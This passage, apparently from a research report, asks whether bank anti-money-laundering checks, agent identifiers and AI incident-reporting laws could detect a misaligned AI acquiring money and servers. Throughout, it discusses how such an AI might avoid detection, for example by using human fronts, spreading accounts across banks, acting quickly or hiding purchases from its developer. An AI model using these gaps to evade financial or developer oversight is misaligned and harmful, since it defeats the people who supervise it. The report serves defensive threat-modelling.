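- afterwards: 80% ÷ 10% = 8

Learning that a session is automated multiplies the odds that it is illicit by this number. If the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, multiplying by 800 raises them to about 1 to 12, which is high enough to justify a review, but multiplying by 8 raises them to only about 1 to 1,250. The bank can still combine automation with other signals, such as a payment to an unfamiliar recipient, though this helps less if innocent agents often make such payments too.

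The loss could matter more for misaligned AI than for ordinary fraud. A thief may be caught by using the wrong device or typing a password badly, but an agent in its user's account has the right password, and the customer really did give it access. The main difference between its session and the customer's own may be that it is automated, which is also true of every well-behaved agent's session.

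Banks' systems already handle a lot of automated traffic. JPMorgan received about 1.89 billion requests for data in June 2025, and only 13 percent resulted from customers' direct activity, according to an internal memo. Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته* describes the memo, relaying a report by CNBC. Much of the rest came from companies such as Plaid, which fetch data at regular intervals. None of these requests were logins or payments, and JPMorgan was using the figures to argue that those companies should pay it fees. The figures show how quickly software can outnumber people once customers connect it, but they don't measure how many agents are in customers' accounts.

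The October restrictions may partly preserve automation's value as a warning sign. If a bank sends approved agents through a separate connection and blocks the rest from the ordinary login page, automation on that page remains unusual and worth investigating. A bank that lets agents use its customers' passwords, even at the customers' own risk, will find it harder to treat automation as a warning.

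### Identifiers for agents

Several companies and researchers have proposed that agents identify themselves. Meta says it is developing Poppy, a protocol that would signal to a business when a personal agent is acting for a customer. An unverified signal would be easy to imitate, so more developed schemes use cryptography to let the business check that it is genuine.

The payment network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, in October 2025. When an approved agent visits an online shop, it digitally signs its messages with a private key. The shop looks up the matching public key and uses it to check that the signature came from that agent. The signature also covers the time and the site being visited, so a copied signature won't work on another site. The agent can add whether it is browsing or buying, and information that helps the shop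 recognise the customer. The scheme is mainly meant to stop shops' defences from blocking good customers' agents along with malicious software.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues, proposes a way for a service to check what a user has allowed an agent to do. It would extend the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The service would receive three digital credentials: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one in which the user authorises the agent and sets limits on what it may do. The service could check all three before acting on a request.

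The third credential could help with the $200 server. If the website owner had authorised her agent to spend no more than $50 a month on hosting, the bank could refuse the payment whether the agent wanted the server for her website or for itself. The bank would also know which agent had tried to exceed its limit and which company to contact. If the agent spent $40 on a server of its own, the credential would give the bank no reason to refuse the payment or contact the company, because it can record what the owner permitted but not why the agent spent the money.

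Identifiers can only identify agents that register. A misaligned AI with a stolen password could log in without an identifier, and its session might then look like the customer's own or like any other unregistered agent's. A missing identifier would be informative only if nearly all innocent agents had one. In the example with 100,000 innocent automated sessions, suppose 99 percent carried a valid identifier and none of the 80 illicit ones did. The bank could flag only the automated sessions without an identifier, about 1,080, and its precision would return to 7.4 percent. If only half of the innocent sessions carried one, the bank would falsely flag about 50,000 sessions and its precision would be 0.16 percent.

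Registration on that scale would require banks, shops and AI companies to accept compatible identifiers, and customers to stop sharing their passwords. The banks' restrictions give agent developers a reason to cooperate, since an agent is less useful if it cannot reach its users' accounts. But a bank that wants to keep its deposits has less reason to offer an approved connection that can move money. Until banks offer one, some customers will probably keep giving agents their passwords, and those agents' sessions will carry no identifier.

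## How much the checks miss, and what the figures measure

Financial checks might give warning of a misaligned AI even if authorities seize little criminal money, because a bank can notice a payment that no authority ever seizes. People who argue that the checks fail usually cite the *seizure rate*, which is the share of criminal money that authorities freeze or confiscate. Every published estimate of that rate is low, but the rate doesn't measure how many payments banks notice.

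### Where the low figures come from

The best-known global estimate is in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011). The usual source for the European Union is *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), a survey by Europol, the EU's police agency. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the lowest figure.

| | Years covered | Money seized or recovered | Estimated criminal money | Share |
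|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC | About 2009–2010 | About $3 billion | $1.6 trillion | 0.2% |
| Europol, seized or frozen | 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion a year | €110 billion a year | 2.2% |
| Europol, confiscated | 2010–2014 | €1.2 billion a year | €110 billion a year | 1.1% |
| Pol | Published in 2020 | About $3 billion a year | $3 trillion a year | 0.1% |

UNODC could not count criminal money directly, so it combined earlier studies to estimate that crime produced $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. Its figure for seizures came from 38 of the 62 countries it analysed, and North America accounted for more than 80 percent of the money seized. The total leaves out any seizures in countries that did not report them, so the true rate may be higher. UNODC asked readers to treat the estimates with caution and gave a range of $1.2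 trillion to $2.3 trillion for the money available. Across that range, the seizure rate varies from about 0.14 to 0.27 percent. Seizures would have to be about five times larger to reach 1 percent of the $1.6 trillion, so the conclusion that the rate is low is much more reliable than the exact figure.

UNODC's report also compared seizures of illicit money with seizures of drugs. Authorities were seizing more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. UNODC thought the lower rate for money was more likely due to countries failing to apply the rules they already had than to money launderers being much smarter than drug traffickers.

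Europol asked the EU's asset recovery offices, which trace criminal property, how much their countries had seized and confiscated. Offices in 25 of the 28 member states replied, but only 21 gave figures for seizures and 15 for confiscations. Europol calculated that the average country seized €96.3 million a year, or 0.018 percent of GDP, and applied that percentage to the whole EU. The €110 billion figure came from a separate research project on illicit markets.

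The 2.2 percent figure depends heavily on Europol's decision to leave the highest and lowest values in each year out of its average. In every year from 2010 to 2014, a single office reported at least €4.4 billion, more than the €2.4 billion Europol estimated for the entire EU. The highest value in 2010 was €9.1 billion, or about 8 percent of the estimated criminal money. Europol may have been right to exclude such values, since offices use different methods to value property and courts later return some of it.

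Confiscation usually comes three to six years after seizure, so Europol's two rates largely describe different cases. Europol also warned that many estimates of criminal profits are "mythical numbers" with unclear data and methods. The European Commission nevertheless repeated the figures in June 2020, as 2 percent frozen and 1 percent confiscated, according to Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*.

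In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol divides about $3 billion in intercepted money by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. UNODC's figures imply almost the same amount of intercepted money, so Pol's rate is lower mainly because he assumes there is more criminal money. The two estimates may therefore share some weaknesses. Pol's full abstract, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), describes the data as "poorly validated".

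Pol also compares the $3 billion with more than $300 billion in compliance costs. The gap is a serious objection to the rules as a way of fighting crime, but it matters less to their value as an early warning of a misaligned AI, because banks would pay these costs anyway.

No official body appears to have published a new global seizure rate in 2025 or 2026. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), an economic study of anti-money-laundering standards, cites estimates between 0.1 and 1.1 percent, including those from UNODC, Europol and Pol. It also cites a 2025 estimate from a coalition against financial crime that puts criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world GDP and laundered money at 2.7 percent. These percentages are the same as UNODC's for 2009, and the dollar amounts are larger apparently only because the figure for world GDP was updated.

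UNODC now helps countries measure their own illicit flows, but *Crime-related illicit financial flows* acknowledges that the results cover too few countries to "allow a global analysis". Even a single trade in a single country is hard to measure. UNODC estimates that cocaine trafficking brought Colombia between $1.2 billion and $8.6 billion a year on average from 2015 to 2019. Dividing the same seizures by the lower estimate would give a seizure rate about seven times as high as dividing them by the upper one.

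### The 2 percent attributed to INTERPOL

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* says the financial industry "detects only about 2 percent" of financial crime flows, citing INTERPOL, the international police organisation. INTERPOL does not appear to have published a document with this figure.

The most likely origin is a remark by Jürgen Stock, then INTERPOL's secretary general. According to The Free Press Journal, he told reporters that only 2 to 3 percent of the money was "tracked and returned to the victims". He added that over 96 percent was not detected, which counts nearly all the unrecovered money as undetected. But a bank may detect a fraud too late to recover anything, or the police may freeze money that a court has not yet returned.

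INTERPOL has also used a lower figure, saying when it launched a centre against financial crime in 2022 that law enforcement was intercepting less than 1 percent of criminal funds. When INTERPOL and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started a joint initiative that September, FATF (2022) attributed the same "less than one per cent" to UNODC. The 2011 estimate was therefore still in official use more than a decade later. McKinsey's 2 percent adds no independent evidence about detection.

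### Seizures, flags and schemes stopped

Seizure rates are easy to confuse with the share of payments flagged, the share of offenders flagged at least once, and the share of schemes stopped. These figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 offenders each run one scheme and make 50 illicit payments of $1,000. Banks flag 250 of the 5,000 payments (5%) and, in doing so, flag 80 of the offenders at least once (80%). The police stop five schemes (5%) and seize $10,000 from each, for a total of $50,000, or 1% of the $5 million paid.

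| Quantity | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Money seized | $50,000 of $5 million | 1% |
| Payments flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 5% |
| Offenders flagged at least once | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Schemes stopped | 5 of 100 | 5% |

Banks could notice most of the offenders even if the authorities failed to seize 99 percent of the money. For early warning, the most important figure is the share of offenders flagged, since one flag may be enough to alert an investigator. The share of schemes stopped matters if the checks are meant to prevent the activity.

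For a bank's flag to lead to a seizure, somebody has to read the bank's report, open an investigation, find the money before the offender spends it and persuade a court to freeze it. If any of these steps fails, the seizure rate falls even though the bank's check worked. The rate can also rise without help from a bank, for example when police find cash in a house search.

Some criminal money never passes through a bank, so no bank can flag it. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews the evidence on anti-money-laundering rules. Sharman (2025) summarises its argument in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, explaining that drug dealers receive cash and can use it to buy more drugs and pay their everyday expenses, so much of the money may never need laundering. UNODC similarly estimated that only 46 percent of retail cocaine profits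 were available for laundering, compared with 92 percent at the wholesale level. UNODC's $1.6 trillion leaves out money spent this way, but Europol's €110 billion includes it.

A flag may also have no effect on the offender. In 2020 journalists published an investigation based on about 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. According to Bank Director, the articles criticised banks for processing suspicious payments worth trillions of dollars despite warnings from their own staff. Axios' *Why money laundering persists* (2020) concluded that banks seemed to have allowed a lot of laundering to continue, though the journalists could not prove that any of the payments were criminal. The leaked reports were only a small selection, so they cannot be used to estimate how often banks process payments that their staff have flagged.

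Research on the whole system finds a similar gap between detection and effect. Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder, but did find evidence that the rules help the authorities act against criminal enterprises. FATF reviews each country's rules about once a decade on a schedule set in advance, and Fracassi and colleagues used the timing of these reviews to estimate their effects. Countries under review detected 31 percent more money laundering cases than other countries, but there was no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years.

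Fracassi and colleagues caution that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short for an effect to appear. Stricter rules could also deter some crimes while bringing others to light, which would leave the recorded total unchanged. Participants at the Bahamas conference objected more broadly to Nazzari and Reuter's pessimism, saying that nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules. This is a good reason not to call the rules useless against crime. For early warning, the 31 percent increase in detected cases is more relevant than the lack of a measurable effect on trafficking, because a check can give warning without reducing crime.

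### Bank reports on people under investigation

It is hard to find out how many offenders banks have flagged. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, complains that governments demand ever more reports from firms but are much less open about what happens to the reports. The criminal investigation division of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is a partial exception, because it publishes figures on how often the people it investigates appear in reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act.

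According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6 percent of the investigations the agency recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 had at least one report associated with the main subject. The share was 87.3 percent for 2022 to 2024 (IRS, 2025) and just over 83 percent for the three years covered by the IRS's *BSA data serves key role in investigating financial crimes* (2023).

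Financial firms must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day whether or not anyone suspects a crime (IRS 2026), so many of these reports don't indicate suspicion. Suspicious activity reports are a better measure of suspicion. In fiscal 2025, 79.7 percent of the investigations the IRS opened had a main subject with at least one such report.

This figure and UNODC's seizure rate of 0.2 percent cover different offenders in different years, so this is not a controlled comparison, but they do not contradict each other. Banks could report most serious financial offenders at least once while the authorities seized almost none of their money.

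The 79.7 percent probably exaggerates how many offenders banks notice, because it counts only people whom the IRS investigated. Suppose there are 10,000 offenders and banks have reported 3,000 of them. If the IRS investigates 20 percent of the reported offenders and 2 percent of the others, its cases will include:

- reported offenders: 20% × 3,000 = 600
- unreported offenders: 2% × 7,000 = 140
- share of investigated offenders with a report: 600 ÷ 740 ≈ 81%

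The IRS would find reports on 81 percent of the people it investigated, even though banks had reported only 30 percent of all offenders. Many of the other 70 percent would never appear in official statistics.

How large is this bias in practice? Only 11.7 percent of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a Bank Secrecy Act report. Even if every one of those had a suspicious activity report on its main subject, the other investigations would still account for 68 percentage points of the 79.7. Those investigations make up 88.3 percent of the total, so at least 77 percent of them also had a subject whom a financial firm had reported as suspicious:

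(79.7 − 11.7) ÷ 88.3 ≈ 77%

This makes the figure more credible, because most of these people came to the IRS's attention some other way, but it does not remove the bias. An agent who receives a tip may search the reports before deciding whether to open a case, and the offenders the IRS never gets a tip about may also be the hardest for banks to notice.

The IRS counts reports "associated" with a subject but does not say whether the bank filed them before the investigation began. Some banks may have filed only after investigators contacted them, as TD Bank did with the Ponzi scheme. A report could also concern something unrelated to the crime being investigated. The IRS does not publish the share of comparable innocent people who have a report, so it is unclear how much more common reports are among offenders.

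About one in nine investigations by the IRS's criminal investigation division started with a report, by its own figures, although its chief, Guy Ficco, says that the data are "often the first signal that something isn't right". Reports seem to help more often after investigators already have a suspect. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that American investigators use them for additional details and corroborating evidence. A report on an account controlled by a misaligned AI might likewise go unused until somebody had another reason to look at the account holder.

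### The chance of at least one flag

A check that misses most accounts can still be likely to produce a warning if a plan needs many accounts. Suppose each account has a 5 percent chance of a flag, and the accounts are independent, meaning that a flag on one makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The checks miss a single account 95 percent of the time, but the chance that they miss every account in the plan is only 8 percent. If an AI opened the accounts one at a time, the chance that a bank had flagged at least one would pass 50 percent at the fourteenth account.

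This result depends on every plan facing the same chance. Suppose instead that the check cannot see half of all plans, perhaps because the AI earns its money from satisfied clients and the payments look normal. Each account in the other half has a 10 percent chance of a flag. The average is still 5 percent per account, but the chance of at least one flag in a plan with 50 accounts falls to:

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 50%

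The difference grows with the number of accounts.

| Number of accounts | Every plan faces 5% | Half face 10%, half face 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the chance never rises above 50 percent, no matter how many accounts the AI opens. A bank that knows only its average miss rate cannot tell which column applies to it. It would also need to know whether its misses are spread evenly or concentrated in particular kinds of plan.

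The misses seem to be concentrated in certain types of scheme. In Project Hertha's simulation, banks found a smaller share of the accounts in new types of scheme than in familiar ones. The IRS found reports on the main subject in 99 percent of its refund fraud cases but only 63 percent of its employment tax evasion cases. An employer that keeps tax it owes the government may look much like any other business to its bank. These examples make the left-hand column look too optimistic, though they don't show how many plans a check cannot detect at all.

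The calculation is also of little use when a plan is small. An agent that rents one server through its user's existing account may face the check only once, so its chance of being flagged would stay at about 5 percent. Larger plans, or plans that require payments over a long time, create more opportunities for detection.

The chance of stopping the plan could be lower than the 92 percent chance of at least one flag. With 50 accounts and a 5 percent chance of a flag on each, banks would flag 2.5 accounts on average. If they closed only those, the AI would lose about a twentieth of its accounts. The flags would do much more damage to the plan if an investigator used them to find the other accounts.

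Innocent customers also accumulate flags. If a large, honest company had 50 accounts and each had a 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A single flag in a large operation is weak evidence of wrongdoing, and an analyst could reasonably dismiss it. Several flags that point to the same hidden controller would be stronger evidence, but only if somebody saw them together.

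### Whether human miss rates apply to an AI

All of these statistics describe people, so applying them to an AI requires an argument that the two cases are similar. The cases differ in ways that could make an AI easier or harder to detect.

Established criminals have learned from their own mistakes and from associates, which is one reason to expect an AI to be easier to detect. Banks keep much of what their software looks for confidential, so an AI that had read a great deal about financial crime might still behave in ways a bank would find odd, at least until it learned from its own mistakes.

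People also have local contacts. Sharman notes that Nazzari and Reuter, like earlier papers by Michele Riccardi and others, describe money laundering as usually small-scale, low-tech and local. A drug dealer may know a shop owner and can spend banknotes without opening an account. An AI has little use for banknotes, and the things it would want to buy, such as computing capacity, usually require electronic payment. If human seizure rates are low partly because so much criminal money stays in cash, those rates may understate how well the checks would work against an AI.

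At the same conference, a speaker named Lawrence from Britain's National Crime Agency gave a different picture of laundering, emphasising cryptocurrency, AI-enabled fraud and international networks while acknowledging that cash remained important. Sharman could not say whether the accounts differed because laundering was changing, because British launderers were more advanced or because one account was wrong. If criminals increasingly work online and across borders, how often the checks miss them will become a better guide to how often the checks would miss an AI.

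Fear of prison makes human offenders cautious. An AI that did not expect punishment might take risks that a person would avoid, and so attract more flags. But fear also keeps many people from attempting a crime, and seizure rates cannot measure this effect, as Fracassi and colleagues point out. An AI might not be deterred in the same way. The threat of prison would still matter to any person who opened accounts on its behalf.

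The checks could miss an AI that acts quickly. A report that a bank files weeks later may still be in time to catch a launderer who uses the same accounts for years, but not an AI that finishes within days. However, unusually fast payments are a common reason for an alert.

An AI could also make many more attempts than a person, because it does not tire and can run as several copies at once. More attempts would produce more flags, but also more accounts that nobody had flagged. If a bank rejected 95 percent of an AI's applications, 1,000 applications would still produce about 50 accounts, whereas a person might give up after a few refusals. The bank's rejection rate would look excellent despite those 50 accounts. The bank would also have about 950 rejected applications to examine, a far larger trail than most human offenders leave.

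Copies of the same model would probably share habits, which could help investigators. A study of cryptocurrency fraud by Siu and Hutchings, which Sharman also summarises, shows how a shared habit can expose a large operation. They used machine learning to search tens of millions of social media posts and videos, and identified 94,821 scam advertisements that promised implausibly high returns within days or even hours. The advertisements led to 1,554 Bitcoin addresses, or one for every 61 advertisements. If an AI's accounts had a similarly distinctive feature in common, a bank that recognised one account might quickly find many others.

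Shared habits would also make the accounts less independent. In the extreme case, 50 accounts behave so similarly that a bank flags either all of them or none. If each account has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of any warning is then 5 percent, rather than the 92 percent it would be if the accounts were independent. The average number of flagged accounts is still 2.5, because the bank flags all 50 in 5 percent of cases and none in the rest.

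If the accounts were at different banks, no single bank would see the shared pattern. Sharman describes banks' tendency to assess risk in isolation as a serious weakness of the system. A new EU provision would let banks share more information about customers, but one of the conference papers argues that the provision conflicts with data protection law and that cautious banks would probably share very little.

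## From a flag to knowing that an AI is behind it

*Recognition* is the step from a flag to knowing that an AI is acting without authority. A check can work as intended without anyone taking that step. Suppose a misaligned AI pays a man to let it run an account in his name, and the bank's software flags the payments. An analyst decides that the man is a money mule, and the bank files a suspicious activity report and closes the account. The report is largely accurate, since the man did let another party use his account, but nobody has learned that an AI was using it.

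To recognise what is behind a flag, investigators must discover both that an AI was making the decisions and that nobody had authorised it to make them. They might establish the first from records of the machines that sent the instructions. They would probably need information from the AI's user or developer to establish the second, and neither normally sees a bank's report.

### What happens after a bank files a report

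Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, an agency that receives suspicious activity reports and makes them available to investigators. The American unit, FinCEN, received 4.8 million of these reports (about 13,000 a day) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 (FinCEN, 2026).

A filed report goes into a database that staff at 464 agencies can search, but filing it does not open an investigation. Investigators typically search for someone they already suspect. Users ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, all but 2.5 million of them through federal agencies' own systems, where some may have been automatic.

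Some people do read reports without a suspect in mind. In 2019 the United States had 149 review teams, according to ABA Banking Journal (2019). These teams of investigators and prosecutors go through the reports from their area. FinCEN's analysts also look for patterns, and sent about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other users in fiscal 2025.

An interested investigator can ask the bank for its supporting documents. If there is reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorism, the investigator can also ask FinCEN to send the suspect's name to financial institutions across the country to find other accounts. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 matches, or about nine for each suspect. Because the banks search by name, this method could quickly reveal that one front had opened accounts at several banks, but it would not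 connect accounts that an AI had opened through different people.

FinCEN generally sends these requests every two weeks, and banks have 14 days to reply, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In the earlier example of the design company, the bank could file its report 51 days after the payment and still meet its deadline. If an investigator read the report that day and just missed a round of requests, the last replies could arrive on day 79:

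51 + 14 + 14 = 79

A US report does not freeze any money either. The bank decides whether to close the account, and police sometimes ask it to keep the account open so they can watch it. If the account stays open and the activity continues, the bank can wait up to 120 days before it files again. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, the bank does not have to review the account manually in the meantime. Britain has a faster procedure, in which a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

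Authorities act fastest when a victim complains. FinCEN uses its Rapid Response Program to ask foreign counterparts to help stop money stolen through online fraud. Victims' cases worth $362.6 million reached the programme in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. That share is far higher than the around 1 percent of criminal money that is seized in general, but it covers only thefts that somebody noticed and reported. If an AI earned its money lawfully, there would be no victim to report it.

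### How often investigators follow up

Nobody publishes the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators read. Law enforcement agencies give FinCEN limited data on how they use the reports, according to a GAO finding quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

The best-known figure comes from the banks. In Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 banks, the participants had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept records of enquiries from law enforcement, the median share of reports with a follow-up was 4 percent. If that share applied to all 19 banks, and each report came from one alert, about one alert in 625 would have led to an enquiry:

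- alerts that led to a report: 640,000 ÷ 16,000,000 = 4%
- alerts that led to an enquiry: 4% × 4% = 0.16%

The institute represents large banks, which have an interest in showing that the present rules waste effort. Its figure also leaves out reports that were useful to investigators who never contacted the bank. The true share of useful reports is therefore probably higher than 4 percent, though it could still be low.

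GAO surveyed staff at six federal agencies, rather than banks, and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, including reports of large cash transactions. Of those who started new investigations, 59 percent had used them. These percentages are compatible with the banks' 4 percent, because an investigator who finds one useful report in a year counts as a user even if thousands of other reports go unread.

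Local police use the reports much less. GAO estimated that relatively few local agencies without direct access to the database requested a search in 2018, and some may not have known the reports existed. This matters for AI because a person whose AI agent had misused an account, or a frightened person acting as a front for an AI, might well go to the local police first.

More recent figures are inconclusive. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users in fiscal 2025, 86 percent said the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination, but FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Those reports require no suspicion, so investigators presumably open suspicious activity reports more often. GAO could not measure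 all use, because nine federal agencies download the data and FinCEN does not track what they do with it.

### Why investigators might not recognise an AI

When a bank reports an AI agent's payments as suspicious, the people best placed to explain the payments are not told. US law forbids the bank and its staff to reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, and the officials who receive it face similar limits. This secrecy stops suspects from moving their money and protects the bank employees who report them. It also means that the user whose agent triggered the report doesn't hear about it, and AI developers cannot search FinCEN's database of these reports.

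The federal secrecy rule protects the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. A bank could therefore ask a customer whether she had approved a payment by her AI agent, as long as it did not mention a report. It might also be able to describe the payment to the agent's developer, if privacy law allowed it. But the bank would first have to suspect that the agent was the problem and know which company had made it.

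Most analysts would never conclude that an AI is behind an account, because ordinary fraud explains nearly every strange account they see. Suppose one suspicious account in 100,000 belongs to a misaligned AI, and an analyst finds evidence that is 100 times as likely to come from such an AI as from a human criminal. The odds that an AI is responsible rise only from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The analyst would reasonably report a human criminal, and would be correct in nearly every such case. Even the developers of ROME, who knew they were training an AI agent on the machines in question, first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

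Evidence that could overcome such odds exists, but the bank, the cloud provider and the developer each hold only part of it. Starting from the bank account, an investigator could obtain their records one after another by court order. Each order takes time and needs a legal basis, and an investigator who had already identified the account holder as a money mule might see no reason to examine his use of a server.

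The same problem arises with human criminals. In September 2026 FinCEN published a study of cryptocurrency investment scams, in which criminals win victims' trust online and then persuade them to invest. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* that financial institutions typically saw only one phase of a scam. FinCEN could describe whole scams because it could compare more than 33,000 reports from about 1,300 institutions. It also had a reason to put those reports together, because it knew what kind of crime it was looking for.

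### What a closed account achieves anyway

A bank can disrupt an AI's plan without knowing that an AI is behind it. If the bank closes an account, the AI can no longer use it, whoever the bank thinks was responsible. At the earlier price of $3 an hour for each chip, eight chips cost $17,280 for a month of 720 hours, so an AI that lost access to that much money would lose a month's use of those chips.

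Repeated closures would also make the AI depend on more people. If each account lasted two months instead of ten, an AI that needed one account at all times would have to find six fronts a year instead of roughly one, and each of them might refuse or tell somebody. A plan with little room for error could fail as a result, and nobody would know what the bank had stopped.

However, the AI would still be running. It could try again with what it had learned, and the bank would treat the next attempt as a new case. Other copies of the same model might behave the same way for other users, and the developer would have no reason to examine them. A developer who did learn of the attempt could retrain or withdraw the model, which no bank can do.

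### Search terms in bank reports

FinCEN asks banks to put a specific phrase in reports about deepfakes. It has many such search terms, and usually introduces them when it warns banks about a type of crime. The scam study began with such an alert and search term in September 2023. FinCEN received roughly 11 million suspicious activity reports over the period the study covered, so the 33,000 in the study were about 0.3 percent of them.

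As of July 2026, FinCEN's list has no term for an AI acting alone, though it has terms for human trafficking during the football World Cup, trade in antiquities and fraud against child nutrition programmes in Minnesota. The closest term is the one for deepfakes, but the alert that introduced it, FinCEN (2024), defines AI as a system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", which would fit a misaligned AI poorly.

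FinCEN can easily create a new term by publishing an alert, but a term only labels a suspicion that the bank already has. The alert would also have to explain what should make an analyst suspect an AI, and there are few confirmed cases to base that advice on. FinCEN could start with AI agents that operate in customers' accounts, because banks have some experience with these and the customer can say what the agent was supposed to do.

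### Information sharing between firms

US financial institutions can register to exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025, up from the more than 6,100 that FinCEN reported a year earlier. Over the same period, suspicious activity reports that mentioned such an exchange rose by 36 percent, from 48,223 to 65,480. The later total is only about 1.4 percent of all suspicious activity reports, and the number of institutions that mentioned an exchange stayed at about 1,690.

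Two banks could use this arrangement to discover that the same hidden party controlled accounts at both. It would cover an AI that moved stolen money, because the banks would suspect money laundering whoever was behind it, but it would fit poorly if the AI's income was lawful. The arrangement is for financial institutions, so cloud providers and AI developers generally cannot take part. Without them, the banks might find the whole network of accounts and still think a human was running it.

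The EU provision on sharing customer information, discussed at the Bahamas conference, has similar limits. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will let banks and other firms with reporting duties form partnerships to exchange information about higher-risk customers. They must first assess the effect on privacy, and they may not drop a customer because of another member's information without assessing that information themselves. Members could share information about an AI's account if it looked like a laundering risk. Cloud providers and AI developers have no reporting duties under these rules, so they cannot join as ordinary members.

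FinCEN Exchange may be a better place to bring in developers. In this voluntary programme, FinCEN, law enforcement and financial institutions meet to discuss particular threats, and other private companies can also take part. FinCEN could invite AI developers and cloud providers to a session on agents. The sessions it lists for fiscal 2025 covered subjects such as fentanyl, Iran and fraud, and none concerned an AI acting alone.

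### What AI developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or injury.

*California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* gives losing control of an agent as an example of a critical safety incident. The enacted definition is narrower, because it covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean more than $1 billion in theft or damage (CalMatters, 2025). An AI that quietly opened an account and rented a few servers would meet neither condition.

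Under the definition, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI that hid its purchases from its developer could qualify, although the developer would have to judge how serious the risk was. The law therefore covers some cases of an AI acting alone, but probably not a typical early attempt to acquire resources.

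The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A large theft by an AI might count as serious harm to property, but an AI acquiring a $200 server would not. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to outside machines, within five days.

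Under both laws, the developer can report an incident only after discovering it. If a model is running on a server that somebody else rented, the first evidence may be in a bank's files, and neither law requires the bank to send it to the developer. A bank employee could report the incident to California, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which the employee could answer only after recognising that an AI was involved.

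SB 53 also leaves open what consequences a report will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a bank could not use them to check whether a developer had lost control of an agent. The office's first annual report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

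### The costs of wider reporting

Asking banks to report more suspected AI activity would add reports to a system that already contains many unhelpful ones. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer describes many of these as based on unusual but lawful conduct. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley has said banks should help law enforcement by providing useful information, "not by overwhelming the system with noise".

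A search term for AI would produce more false matches if banks used it less carefully. Suppose that ten of the 4.8 million reports filed in a year concern a misaligned AI, and banks attach the term to nine of them. The table shows what happens if they also attach it to some of the other reports by mistake.

| Other reports that carry the term | False uses a year | Reports to read each day | Precision |
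|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,800 | 13 | 0.19% |
| 5% | 240,000 | 658 | 0.004% |

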